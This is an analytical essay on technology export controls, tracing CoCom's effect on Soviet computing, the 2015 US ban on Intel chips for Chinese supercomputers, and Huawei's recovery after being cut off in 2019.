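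The embargo only partly explains the distance between Soviet and Western computing. Soviet specialists could read Western journals, but their own government restricted their travel, so they met Western engineers less often than they could have. The Soviet military could have had better computers sooner if it had pressed for them. Over about 15 years, Soviet factories made perhaps 3,000 units of the M-20, an important military and industrial computer, and its transistor version. IBM built more than 14,000 of its 1400 series between 1960 and 1963.

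By the mid-1960s, Soviet planners wanted computers for record-keeping as well as calculation. They needed a compatible family of small and large machines that ran the same programs, so that a growing enterprise could buy a bigger computer without rewriting its programs. IBM began producing such a family, the System/360, in the mid-1960s and had built over 35,000 machines by 1970. The Soviet equivalent, the Ural-10 series, was hard to program and probably numbered fewer than 1,000 machines.

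Drawing on declassified Soviet archives, Bodrova and Kalinov (2025) report in *How IBM Won* that the Soviet leadership accepted in 1967 that its efforts to speed up computer development had failed and that the gap was still growing. After comparing proposals from several departments, it decided to borrow American models, ignoring alternatives from leading scientists. The official history dates the decision to December 1969, when the Soviet Union and its allies signed a cooperation agreement, but a senior official of the Academy of Sciences had leaked the plan about five years earlier (Holland, 1974, *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*). These dates may mark different stages of one decision. The allies argued about the design for some time, and East Germany, which was already working from IBM's design, pressed the others to adopt it.

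The new machines were called Ryad, the Russian word for "series". Copying a proven design looked safe, and it promised access to IBM's enormous stock of software. After nearly two decades of embargo, the Soviet government still insisted on making its computers at home, but it had given up designing its main line independently.

### What copying and theft achieved

The Soviet Union put great effort into getting technology it could not buy openly. Lind and Mastanduno's *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Texas National Security Review, 2025) describes how the KGB, the Soviet security service, set up a directorate in 1963 to acquire Western technology. By the early 1980s about 1,000 of its agents were doing this work worldwide, about 60 of them at the consulate near Silicon Valley. A favourite method, according to Time's *Playing Computer Catch-Up*, was to set up bogus companies in Western Europe that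 bought computers and smuggled them to Moscow.

According to the CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980), IBM's documents, both public and proprietary, helped the Ryad engineers more than studying IBM hardware did. The Soviet computers used different circuits, so the engineers had to write their own microcode, the basic instructions that control a processor. Western experts judged that the Soviet bloc took about as long to duplicate IBM's operating systems as IBM had taken to write them. The commands stayed in English, so some operators had to keep a dictionary at hand.

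The Soviet Union also struggled to use technology it bought legally. In 1976 a Japanese company delivered a complete factory in Yerevan for making plated-wire memory, which appealed to the military because it resists radiation. The company stopped making such memory itself that same year. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) puts the factory's capacity at 120 million bits a year. In its first 18 months the factory made fewer than eight million bits, under 5% of what it could have made, because Soviet base metals were poor.

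The table gathers estimates of the lag at several dates. The Defense Department's figures are those that Lind and Mastanduno report.

| Date | Technology | Soviet lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 | First stored-program computer | 2 years (behind Britain) | Goodman |
| Mid-1970s | General-purpose computers | About 7 years | CIA, 1980 |
| Mid-1970s | Microelectronics | 10–12 years | Defense Department |
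| Mid-1980s | Microelectronics | 4–6 years | Defense Department |
| Late 1984 | Microprocessors | 4–6 years | CIA, 1985 |
| Late 1984 | Mainframes | 7–8 years | CIA, 1985 |
| Late 1984 | High-performance magnetic disks | About 10 years | CIA, 1985 |

The mainframe figure compares the dates when equivalent machines first reached customers. The CIA estimated that the gap would be about four years longer if the comparison included quantity, quality and value for money, and it expected the American lead to grow. The first two generations of Ryad each arrived seven to eight years after their IBM counterparts. A country that takes seven years to copy a design will stay seven years behind, even if its spies steal every design, unless it learns to copy faster or design its own machines.

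Microelectronics may be an exception. The Defense Department said Soviet theft had cut the American lead by more than half in a decade. But Maurice Mountain, who had directed the department's export control effort, put the lead in electronics at only about two to five years in 1978. The department also wanted stricter controls, so it had a reason to make the losses look large.

### Three lessons from CoCom

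Drawing on this history, Lind and Mastanduno argue that control lists grow and enforcement weakens, that the target obtains key technology anyway, and that the allies quarrel.

Export control lists grow for several reasons. Civilian industry supports military power, so it is hard to say where a strategic embargo should stop. Presidents also use controls to punish unrelated behaviour, and politicians attack any sale that later looks foolish. When Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in 1979, some rode in trucks from a plant with Western equipment, and Washington then pressed its allies to tighten controls, even on personal computers. In 1976 a Defense Department panel under Fred Bucy, an executive at Texas Instruments, had already recommended controlling design and manufacturing know-how rather than finished products.

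The number of embargoed items rose and fell. The Office of Technology Assessment reports an estimate of 86 in November 1949, 285 in January 1952, 118 in July 1958 and 149 in March 1976. A count doesn't show how much each item covers, but these figures look more like tightening in a crisis and loosening afterwards than steady growth. Exceptions to the embargo followed the same pattern. According to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, their value rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977 as relations improved, and after the invasion of Afghanistan the United States persuaded its partners to allow none. Much of what Lind and Mastanduno describe as weakening was therefore a relaxation that the members had agreed on.

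The evidence of leakage is stronger. In 1982 the CIA's deputy director said that about 75% of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands had come through the intelligence services. This figure doesn't measure how much the Soviet Union wanted but failed to get. In the most notorious leak, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines, which a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba had refused at first but changed its mind when it learned that French firms were selling similar equipment.

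The worst quarrel among the allies came after Poland's government declared martial law in 1981. The United States was already unhappy about a pipeline that Western Europe was building with the Soviet Union, and it then extended its sanctions to foreign companies. European governments told their firms to ignore the embargo and honour their contracts. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend."

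CoCom members had milder resentments that predated the pipeline dispute. French officials told the Office of Technology Assessment in the late 1970s that members blocked each other's sales until they had a competing product of their own. France had itself benefited from American strictness in 1978, when President Carter refused to let Sperry-Univac sell a computer to the Soviet news agency Tass and a French firm won the contract. Daniels and Krige give some support to the suspicion of commercial motives, arguing that market share in high technology became an aim of American controls in the 1980s, with Japan as the main competitor. Still, the French and West German officials also called CoCom useful, and it outlived the pipeline dispute by more than a decade.

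### Little commitment left to provoke

The timing in this case counts against the claim that denial creates commitment. Soviet computing began before CoCom, and the wish for independence shaped it from early on. Ryad, the largest later effort, did not follow any new restriction that would explain it, and the embargo list in 1969 was little more than half as long as in 1952. Goodman attributes the change of policy mainly to falling growth rates and the difficulty of running a planned economy, and secondarily to military pressure.

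Without the embargo, Soviet enterprises would presumably have imported more computers, and the government would perhaps have spent less on Ryad. But the government made poor use of the Western technology it could get, which suggests that open trade would not have changed its policy much. East Germany is a rough comparison because it faced the same embargo and worked from the same IBM designs. CIA analysts found that the workmanship on one East German circuit board was close to Western standards. The East Germans had better engineering experience and also easier access to West German technology, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the embargo from that of domestic skill.

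Détente, the thaw of the 1970s, comes closest to testing whether the Soviet bloc's commitment would persist once controls eased. CoCom approved $21 million of computer exceptions in 1971 and $168 million in 1977, and over the same years the bloc developed a second generation of Ryad machines. The commitment survived, but the loosening was only partial, and CoCom's members could revoke it at any time and soon did.

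The commitment also failed to close the gap. In 1985 the CIA attributed the lag to rigid central planning, secrecy between institutes, production quotas that rewarded quantity over quality, managers with no reason to take risks, and officials' fear that computers would loosen their control of information. It did not list the embargo as a cause. Like Japan's synthetic fuel plan, Ryad had plenty of political backing but too little of the practical skill needed to turn a design into a reliable product.

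### The case that the embargo was worth its cost

Defenders of CoCom can accept nearly all of this. NATO could not match the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, in troops and conventional weapons. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) explains that NATO relied on better technology instead, which committed it to controlling exports. On this view, the embargo succeeded if it kept Soviet forces some years behind in technology, even if they remained dangerous.

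There is reasonable evidence that the embargo held back Soviet military power. The economist Philip Hanson, who wrote a leading study of Soviet technology imports, concluded that it was "probably" an important constraint. The CIA thought in 1985 that the shortage of fast computers had cancelled, delayed or weakened some military systems, particularly in missile defence. It also expected that a complete factory or detailed production know-how from abroad could close a specific gap, at least for a time. That is a good argument for withholding such things, even though the Yerevan plant shows how such a gift could go to waste.

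The embargo also did only modest harm to the West. Trade with the Warsaw Pact never exceeded about 10% of the CoCom countries' total, and quarrels between allies, however bitter, did not break up NATO. No one can say how many years of the Soviet lag the embargo caused. Soviet inefficiency probably caused more of them, but it also made the embargo more effective, because the Soviet economy could not improve on the technology it stole and had to keep stealing.

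### Where the comparison with China breaks down

Some American analysts want to revive the arrangement against China. Marks (2023) calls for a new CoCom with effective enforcement but acknowledges that China's place in the world economy makes the task far harder. Lind and Mastanduno advise against it. The United States and its close partners again dominate the most advanced technology, so in that respect conditions are as good as they were. But China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, so a strict embargo would cost them much more than the old one did. The Netherlands and Germany also face no direct military threat from China, whereas Soviet forces were stationed in the middle of Europe.

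The difference in manufacturing skill may matter even more. Chinese firms sell about 80% of the world's exported solar cells and a similar share of its lithium-ion batteries. In both industries, they absorbed foreign knowledge and then improved on it, which the Soviet Union rarely managed outside the military. Lind and Mastanduno point to Huawei's recovery from American sanctions as a sign that Chinese firms can adapt, and suggest that today's chip controls may even speed up Chinese innovation.

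Export controls can also push more buyers towards domestic suppliers in China than they could in the Soviet Union, because China's economy is more open. Chinese manufacturers had far more foreign suppliers to lose than Soviet computer users, who bought so little from the West that an embargo could not make many of them switch.

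## The 2015 ban on processors for Chinese supercomputers

Intel was one of the foreign suppliers China stood to lose. In June 2013, Tianhe-2, a machine in the southern city of Guangzhou that used Intel processors, became the fastest computer in the world. The US government stopped Intel from supplying an upgrade in 2015, and sixteen months later, in June 2016, a machine with Chinese processors took first place. This sequence is weak evidence that the ban backfired by driving China to replace American chips, because the new machine came from a different institution and its designers had started long before the ban.

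### What Washington refused

The ranking, called the TOP500, lists the world's fastest computers every June and November. It uses a test called Linpack, in which a computer solves a huge system of linear equations, and operators choose whether to submit their results. Tianhe-2 scored 33.9 petaflops (quadrillion calculations per second) against a theoretical peak of 54.9. The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a Chinese military university, built it from 16,000 units called nodes. Each node had two ordinary Intel processors and three Intel accelerators, chips with many simple cores that do most of the arithmetic.

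NUDT planned to roughly double Tianhe-2's peak performance. TOP500's *Uncle Sam Shocks Intel With a Ban on Xeon Supercomputers in China* (2015) describes an expansion to as much as 110 petaflops during 2015, using more of the same Intel parts, which Intel had originally sold at a discount of nearly 70%. According to Feldman's *Tianhe-2 Supercomputer Being Upgraded to 95 Petaflops* (2017), the plan was to install Knights Landing, Intel's next accelerator.

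Intel told The Register (2015) that the Commerce Department had notified it in August 2014 that it needed a licence to ship these parts for certain supercomputer projects of Inspur, a Chinese customer. Intel applied, and the department refused. Then, on 18 February 2015, the department's export control office put NUDT and the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin on the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) says the department listed NUDT because it had used American components to build Tianhe-2 and its predecessor Tianhe-1A, which the US government believed served "nuclear explosive activities". The notice gives no evidence for this.

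The stated purpose was narrow, but the rule required a licence for every item under American export jurisdiction, including ordinary parts. American officials would review applications for the four Chinese institutions case by case, but would apply a presumption of denial to the Pakistani and Emirati entities listed in the same notice.

### TaihuLight was already under way

Sunway TaihuLight, in the eastern city of Wuxi, entered the list in first place in June 2016 with 93 petaflops, nearly three times Tianhe-2's score. The National Research Center of Parallel Computer Engineering and Technology, rather than NUDT, built it. It had 40,960 SW26010 processors, each with 256 simple cores for calculation, managed by four cores that were more capable.

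That chip belonged to the ShenWei processor series, which was announced in 2006, according to WikiChip's *SunWay*. In 2011 the Jinan supercomputing centre unveiled BlueLight, which ran on 8,704 ShenWei 1600 chips. Computerworld called it China's first supercomputer to rely entirely on homegrown microprocessors. BlueLight came from the same research centre as TaihuLight. *Shenwei-26010* (2021), a technical account of TaihuLight's chip, describes that chip as a development of the ShenWei 1600.

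Two engineering papers narrow the date further. *Cooperative Computing Techniques for a Deeply Fused and Heterogeneous Many-Core Processor* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2015) describes a working prototype with 256 calculating cores and four managing cores, the same arrangement as the later SW26010. The team submitted the paper on 13 November 2013, fifteen months before the Entity List notice, but revised it in October 2014, so some details may have been added then. That same month they submitted *一种面向高性能计算的自主众核处理器结构* ("A homegrown many-core processor architecture for high-performance computing"; Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2015), which reported that they had finished designing a prototype chip. *The Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer* (Fu, Liao and colleagues, 2016), the official description of the machine, cites the first paper for the SW26010's architecture.

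The prototype chip peaked at a little over one teraflop (a thousandth of a petaflop) and the finished chip at about three, so much engineering remained. But the project already had funding, which China's Ministry of Science and Technology (2016), in *Independent & Controllable "Sunway TaihuLight" Crowned as World's Fastest Supercomputer*, traces to programmes of the 2011–2015 five-year plan. The ministry says the machine was in place at Wuxi by the end of 2015. That was ten months after the listing, too little time to design a 260-core processor, manufacture more than 40,000 of them and assemble the machine. Feldman (2016), in *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine*, also thought the embargo "probably didn't impact" TaihuLight's timetable.

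The programme began before the 2015 ban, so the ban cannot have prompted it, but other foreign restrictions could have. The United States had limited computer sales to Chinese military buyers since the 1990s, and Chinese officials who expected more refusals had reason to begin early.

First place also made TaihuLight look more capable than it was. It had 1.3 petabytes of memory, slightly less than Japan's K computer, which was about a ninth as fast, and scientists had to rework large programs to run on its unusual chips. But Jack Dongarra, one of the compilers of the TOP500, concluded that it was "not just a stunt machine", and three scientific programs that ran on it reached the final of the Gordon Bell Prize, the main award for supercomputing applications.

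### Tianhe-2A and the Chinese accelerator

The ban did change what the engineers built at Guangzhou. NUDT replaced Intel's accelerators with its own, the Matrix-2000, and the upgraded machine, Tianhe-2A, appeared in TOP500's *June 2018* (2018).

| | Tianhe-2, 2013 | Upgrade planned with Intel parts | Tianhe-2A, June 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accelerator** | Intel Xeon Phi | Intel Xeon Phi | Matrix-2000 |
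| **Peak (petaflops)** | 54.9 | 100–110 | 100.7 |
| **Linpack (petaflops)** | 33.9 | – | 61.4 |
| **World rank** | 1 | – | 4 |

NUDT reached roughly the peak performance it had wanted, but late. The Next Platform, a trade publication, reported in July 2015 that observers had expected the Intel upgrade in time for that November's list, which would make the delay 31 months. The ban may not account for all of it, because Intel did not put Knights Landing on general sale until mid-2016. If NUDT was waiting for that chip, the ban delayed the upgrade by closer to two years.

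Dongarra attended the 2017 conference in China where NUDT presented the new machine. In a report quoted by HPCwire (2017), he wrote that NUDT had hoped to install the Matrix-2000 by 2016, and that it produced a chip on par with Knights Landing about two years after the embargo. He called that "an impressive result", especially since NUDT also had to write the software.

It is less clear that the ban created the Matrix-2000. The Next Platform's *China Arms Upgraded Tianhe-2A Hybrid Supercomputer* (2017) said that the chip came into being because of the American action, but two years earlier the same publication had inferred that NUDT had already developed and tested the design. Yutong Lu, the system's designer, had presented the accelerator in July 2015, five months after the listing, with a peak of about 2.4 teraflops, which the finished chip matched. Lu also said that NUDT had worked for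 a number of years on digital signal processors, the type of chip from which the Matrix-2000 derives. The later delays suggest that the design was less finished than The Next Platform had inferred. The ban probably turned what might have remained a research project at NUDT into the main component of a national flagship.

The ban also did not make Tianhe-2A independent of Intel. NUDT kept the old Intel processors that run alongside the accelerators. It needed 3,584 more of them, at two per node, because it enlarged the machine from 16,000 nodes to 17,792. NUDT may have had spares.

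### Why "banned, then succeeded" is weak evidence

A leading processor takes years to develop. Five years passed between BlueLight and TaihuLight, even though the same organisation built both and had an earlier chip to start from. If a success arrives within a year or two of a ban, work on it therefore almost certainly began before the ban. Critics of export controls most like to cite these quick successes, but they are the least likely to have been caused by the controls.

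The timing test avoids this mistake by looking at when a programme started rather than when its product appeared. TaihuLight fails the test, so it does not support the critics of containment. Tianhe-2A passes in part, since NUDT chose a Chinese accelerator for it only after losing the Intel one. But it is a modest example of hardened commitment, and its capability supports the case for containment, because the replacement came late and entered the list in fourth place. Feldman thought that without the ban Tianhe-2 would probably have reached 100 petaflops well before TaihuLight came online, in which case China would still have led the world, but with American chips.

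A programme that began, or received much more money, after February 2015 would be better evidence for the critics. Feldman wrote in 2016 that the embargo had prompted a more concerted Chinese effort to make such chips, and Electronics360's *Intel Blocked From Supplying Chinese Supercomputer* (2015) had predicted this within days of the news. Both claims are plausible, but neither source gives a budget that can be compared with an earlier one. In 2017 China also had three prototypes for an exascale computer (one capable of a thousand petaflops), and the one from Sugon used the x86 architecture of Intel and AMD. The Chinese government would be unlikely to have backed that prototype if it had resolved in 2015 never to depend on American designs again.

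The case for the ban is also weak. It delayed one machine, but a faster one, TaihuLight, was running at Wuxi before the end of the year. If Chinese weapons scientists needed more computing power, they could presumably have used TaihuLight after adapting their programs to its chips. The ban would have been more effective if China had not had a second supplier so close to finishing.

### More listings, fewer factories

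In June 2019, the Bureau of Industry and Security added five Chinese organizations to the Entity List. Its *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) identifies two of them, Sugon and the Chinese military's Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, as the leaders of China's exascale effort together with NUDT, which was already listed. The other three were related to Sugon, and the law firm Winston & Strawn names them as Higon and two chip firms in Chengdu. AMD had licensed an x86 processor design to joint ventures with Higon in 2016, so the listing cut off a source of American designs as well as parts.

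In April 2021 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2021) added seven more organisations to the list. Four were supercomputing centres, including those at Wuxi and Shenzhen. The other three designed processors: the Shanghai centre behind the ShenWei series, Sunway Microelectronics, and the Tianjin company Phytium. Besides withholding finished American chips from Chinese machines, Washington was now targeting the Chinese chips that had replaced them.

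Phytium was vulnerable because it designed chips but owned no factory. It relied on TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced processors, and TSMC stopped taking new orders from Phytium soon after the listing. The October 2022 controls went further and covered chips that foreign factories make with American technology for Chinese supercomputers.

The ShenWei designers had less to lose from being cut off from foreign factories. WikiChip lists the series' manufacturer as SMIC, a Chinese company, and the SW26010 used a 28-nanometre process, already well behind the best available in 2016. The designers made up for the older process with an efficient design and very many chips. Losing foreign factories therefore hurt the firms that had worked most closely with foreign suppliers and strengthened the relative position of the most self-reliant programme within China.

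### What secrecy costs the controlling state

Chinese engineers had always withheld some details. They did not reveal the manufacturing process of the SW26010 in 2016, and NUDT told Dongarra only that a factory in China had made the Matrix-2000. But they announced the machines, submitted results and explained the designs at conferences. After the 2019 listings, they largely stopped doing so for their fastest computers.

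The successor to TaihuLight shows the change. Tom's Hardware reports that details of the machine and its 384-core processor, the SW26010 Pro, first emerged in 2021. The Next Platform had to reconstruct the machine's design from a paper in a Chinese scientific journal, and concluded that it could reach exascale-class performance. China did not submit an exascale result, though one would easily have won first place in 2021, when the leading machine on the list, in Japan, scored 442 petaflops.

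The listings gave Chinese institutions good reason to keep quiet about their supercomputers. The 2015 notice cited two machines that had become famous by topping the TOP500, and the 2019 notice cited Sugon for having "publicly acknowledged" military uses of its computers. A centre that publishes a record also shows American officials which chip to investigate, who designed it and perhaps which factory made it. Caution could therefore explain the silence even if no Chinese official were angry at the United States.

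The silence makes it harder for the United States to tell whether its controls work. China had 206 systems on the TOP500 in June 2018, according to ServerWatch, and 18 in November 2026. Part of that fall reflects machines that nobody submitted, so the list is a poor measure of how much the controls have held back Chinese supercomputing. Officials also lose the technical detail they need to write narrow rules. In 2017 an American scientist could go to Guangzhou and learn the Matrix-2000's core count, clock speed and memory channels. Without such information, a cautious government tends to assume that the hidden machines are powerful and military and to write broader rules, which give Chinese institutions more reason to hide their machines.

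China returned to the top of the TOP500 list in June 2026 with LineShine, which kept first place in November. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) gives its score as 2.198 exaflops (2,198 petaflops). Ma (2026), in *China's LineShine retains top world supercomputer ranking, leads two global benchmarks*, puts it 21% ahead of the second-place machine, El Capitan in the United States. Both reports come from Chinese state media, but the scores come from the TOP500. Ma describes the technology as domestic, from the processors up. LineShine uses no separate accelerators, which were among the parts Intel could not deliver in 2015. It is housed at the Shenzhen centre that Washington put on the Entity List in 2021.

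LineShine is much better evidence of Chinese capability than of how the controls affected Chinese commitment. It appeared five years after the Shenzhen listing and eleven after the Intel ban, so either could have shaped it, but so could many other events in that time. The timing test requires knowing when its processor programme began, and no equivalent of the 2013 ShenWei paper has established that date. Having the fastest supercomputer also means less than it did in 2016. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown as AI data centers*, reports that the November list had the fewest new systems in its history because new hardware is going into AI data centres.

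## Huawei after it was cut off in 2019

Huawei lost access to TSMC in 2020, before Phytium did, and was a far bigger customer. It makes telecommunications equipment, phones and, through its subsidiary HiSilicon, chips. It shipped more than 240 million smartphones in 2019, according to its *2019 Annual Report*. Critics of export controls often cite Huawei as a company that Washington made stronger by trying to stop it. Huawei now spends much more on research than it did in 2019, and its AI chips compete with Nvidia's in China. But it sells far fewer phones, and it had begun preparing substitutes for American technology before the ban.

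### What Huawei lost

On 16 May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei and 68 of its affiliates, including HiSilicon, on the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) justifies this mainly by citing a criminal indictment that accused Huawei of supplying American goods and services to Iran without a licence and deceiving officials about it. Suppliers would need a licence to sell to Huawei, and officials would normally refuse it.

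Google could no longer provide its services on new Huawei phones. Huawei could keep using Android's open-source core, but without the Play Store, Maps or Gmail. This made little difference in China, where Google's services were already unavailable, but mattered a great deal abroad. Converge Digest's *Huawei reports robust 2019 revenue* (2020) shows revenue rising 36.2% in China that year and falling 13.9% in the rest of the Asia-Pacific region, although some governments were also shutting Huawei out of their 5G networks.

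Huawei also lost updates and support for American chip-design software, which engineers use to lay out and check a chip's billions of transistors before manufacturing. But TSMC could still manufacture HiSilicon's designs, because the 2019 listing did not restrict most chips made in Taiwan.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) closed that gap in May 2020 by extending the "foreign-produced direct product rule", which requires an American licence for chips made abroad with certain American software or equipment if the seller knows they are going to Huawei. At first the rule covered only items that Huawei had "produced or developed", so Huawei could still buy ready-made chips designed by other companies. A second rule in August dropped this condition, according to the law firm Covington's *Commerce Department Further Restricts Huawei Access to U.S. Technology Abroad* (2020). Nearly every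 advanced chip factory uses American tools, so Huawei now depended on American licences for almost any advanced chip.

The August rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), also ended a temporary licence that had let companies maintain existing Huawei networks and phones. The rule added 38 more affiliates to the list, over half of them cloud-computing units.

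By Glaser's reasoning, the 2020 rules probably gave Chinese officials better grounds than the 2019 listing for suspecting that the United States wanted to contain China. Without that aim, the United States might still have punished a company for breaking sanctions on Iran, but it would have had less reason to stop factories in Taiwan from making phone chips for that company.

### Revenue, research and phones

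The financial damage came late. Huawei's *Annual Report 2021* shows that revenue grew by 19% in 2019, the year of the listing, and by another 4% in 2020, to 891.4 billion yuan, before falling by 29% in 2021. Huawei had stockpiled chips, and TSMC kept supplying it until September 2020. The timing suggests that losing TSMC hurt Huawei more than losing American suppliers had. TelecomLead's *Huawei 2025 Revenue Growth Slows to 2.2%* attributes the 2021 fall to the loss of both advanced chips and Google's Android ecosystem. The sale of Honor, Huawei's cheaper phone brand, in November 2020 also contributed, but Huawei sold it because it could not get enough parts.

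Huawei's *Annual Report 2024* and its 2025 results (Huawei, 2026) show the recovery. The table gives amounts in billions of yuan, and the 2024 research figure comes from Xinhua Silk Road.

| | 2019 | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Revenue** | 858.8 | 636.8 | 862.1 | 880.9 |
| **Net profit** | 62.7 | 113.7 | 62.6 | 68.0 |
| **Research and development** | 131.7 | 142.7 | 179.7 | 192.3 |
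| **Research as a share of revenue** | 15.3% | 22.4% | 20.8% | 21.8% |

Much of Huawei's high profit in 2021 came from selling Honor and other businesses, so it is a poor guide to how the company was doing. In 2025, revenue was still slightly below its 2020 peak. If Huawei had held its 2020 revenue for the next five years, it would have taken in about 731 billion yuan (roughly $100 billion) more than it did. This is a modest baseline, since the company had been growing by 19% a year.

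Phones account for much of the loss. Huawei was briefly the world's largest phone seller in mid-2020. By 2024 it was shipping only a little over 45 million a year, according to an estimate in the Reuters story *After years of survival, China's Huawei returns to revenue peak* (Fidelity). Revenue from its consumer business, which also sells tablets, watches and other devices, was 339.0 billion yuan in 2024 (TelecomLead's *Huawei highlights telecom innovations in 2024 annual report*), 27% less than in 2019.

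Huawei has done much better at home. Omdia's *Mainland China's Smartphone Market Declined 1% in 2025* (2026) reports that Huawei shipped 46.8 million phones in China in 2025, making it the market leader for the first time in five years. Its share was only 17%, barely ahead of Vivo and Apple. The lead has since widened. IDC's *Rising Component Costs Push Smartphone Prices Higher* (2026) reports that Huawei's shipments grew by 17.3% in the third quarter of 2026, while the Chinese market shrank by 15.4%. Huawei's share reached 21.1%, according to a Chinese financial news report, 金融界's *2026年三季度国内手机出货量同比下滑15.4%，华为成前六大厂商中唯一正增长品牌* (2026).

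### An operating system without Android

Huawei introduced its own operating system, HarmonyOS, in August 2019 and brought it to phones in 2021. The company reported 220 million devices running HarmonyOS at the end of 2021 and more than a billion at the end of 2024. These totals make Huawei look more independent than it was, because the early phone versions used Android code and ran Android apps.

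HarmonyOS 5, launched in 2024, dropped that support, so developers had to write new versions of their apps. By the end of 2025, 36 million devices were running HarmonyOS 5 or its successor, and Huawei's store had more than 350,000 apps and services (TechNode's *Huawei highlights AI, HarmonyOS and auto momentum in annual report* (2026)). This is a real achievement because new operating systems usually fail for lack of apps. But 36 million is a small fraction of the billion devices, and the new system does little for buyers abroad who want Google's services.

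### The 2023 phone chip

In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a HiSilicon processor that SMIC had made using a 7-nanometre process. The figure labels a generation of manufacturing, and a lower one generally means smaller transistors and a faster or more efficient chip. The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, called the phone "disturbing".

SMIC made the chip with foreign machines. *Balancing the Ledger*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes SMIC's dependence on deep ultraviolet lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML and on other tools from American suppliers. Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. SMIC could not buy ASML's newer extreme ultraviolet machines, which print finer patterns, so it had to use the older ones to expose some layers several times. Each extra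 exposure adds cost and another chance of error. More than a year later, the share of usable chips still limited how many phones Huawei could make, according to the Reuters story.

Huawei's 2023 chip surprised people who had expected the company to have no advanced processor. But it was made with an older generation of manufacturing technology than Huawei's 2020 flagship processor, which TSMC had produced at the 5-nanometre level.

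Huawei was more successful at replacing its suppliers of other phone parts. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* reports that the Pura 70 series, released in 2024, had 33 components from China and five from elsewhere. That puts the Chinese share at 87%, but this figure counts a cheap connector the same as a memory chip and leaves out the foreign machines used to make the Chinese parts.

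### Ascend and the chips from Taiwan

Ascend is Huawei's line of processors for training and running AI models. Huawei launched the Ascend 910 in 2019 and called it the world's fastest AI processor. TSMC made the chip, so the 2020 rules should have forced Huawei to rely on SMIC.

CSIS reports that Huawei kept using TSMC by ordering through shell companies, and that TSMC made about two million chiplets for them before it discovered the deception and stopped. A chiplet is a piece of silicon that a manufacturer combines with others in one package. Huawei planned to put two in each Ascend 910C, so the supply was enough for up to a million processors. The number of these processors therefore partly reflects Taiwanese output, not just what Chinese factories can make.

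Huawei announced in 2025 that its next generation of AI processors, the Ascend 950, would use high-bandwidth memory of Huawei's own design. This memory sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly. The United States had restricted sales of it to China in December 2024. Huawei was by then replacing a second important component in addition to the silicon from TSMC.

The Chinese state also helped create the market for Ascend. According to Huawei's 2021 report, more than 20 Chinese cities were planning or building AI computing centres with Ascend as their platform. Private companies had good reasons to prefer Nvidia's chips and software, so public projects gave Huawei customers while its own software improved. Huawei benefited indirectly from state support for its suppliers, too. China reportedly gave 190 listed chipmakers $1.8 billion in direct subsidies in 2022, on top of much larger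 investments by state funds.

### Preparations before the ban

Huawei founded HiSilicon in 2004, fifteen years before the listing. The day after the listing took effect, HiSilicon's president, He Tingbo, told employees in a letter that the company had spent years designing backup chips for the day it lost American supplies, and that these would now go into use. Two months earlier, the head of Huawei's consumer business had said publicly that Huawei had an operating system ready in case it lost access to American ones. The Ascend 910 went on sale in August 2019, so its design must also predate the listing.

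Research spending tells a similar story. Huawei put its total for the ten years to 2024 at 1,249 billion yuan and its total for the ten years to 2025 at 1,382 billion. The two periods share nine years, so the difference of 133 billion is the spending of 2025 minus that of 2015. Since Huawei spent 192.3 billion in 2025, it must have spent about 59 billion in 2015. Its research budget therefore grew by about 22% a year from 2015 to 2019, and by only 6.5% a year from 2019 to 2025. (Some of the 2019 spending may already have been a response to the ban.)

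The ban may not have increased Huawei's total research spending. If the company had never faced a ban, had kept spending 15.3% of revenue on research and had grown by just 6.5% a year, its research budget in 2025 would have been the same. Research rose from 15.3% to 21.8% of revenue, and critics can fairly say that this shows determination, since few companies raise research spending in a year when their sales fall by more than a quarter.

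### What the ban changed

The ban probably changed what Huawei spent its money on. Before 2019, Huawei kept backup chips as insurance and could leave them unfinished as long as the foreign ones were better. After the ban, its engineers had to get the backups into products. "Our fight to survive isn't over yet," the rotating chairman, Guo Ping, wrote in Huawei's 2021 report, which also describes backup supply networks at several levels.

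The Chinese phone makers Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo kept their access to TSMC's factories and Google's services. They went on using foreign-made processors in their best phones and still build their software on Android, even though they had the same government as Huawei and the same official encouragement to buy Chinese. The comparison is imperfect because none of them had a chip designer as strong as HiSilicon, but it is good evidence that Huawei would not have moved its flagship phones to SMIC in 2023 without the ban.

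The move also changed what Chinese suppliers could expect from Huawei. Local parts makers had previously competed with the world's best firms for Huawei's orders and usually had little chance of winning the most demanding ones. Once the foreign firms needed licences, local suppliers could count on large orders and on Huawei's engineers to help fix faults in their parts. SMIC gained a customer willing to pay for 7-nanometre chips that would have been too expensive for a buyer with access to TSMC.

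Huawei's place in national policy also changed. It had been a successful private company that bought from the best suppliers, and its interests did not always match the government's wish for self-reliance. After 2020 it needed what the government wanted, including better Chinese factories and a domestic market for Chinese AI chips. Local governments that bought Huawei's Ascend systems were supporting both the company and a national goal.

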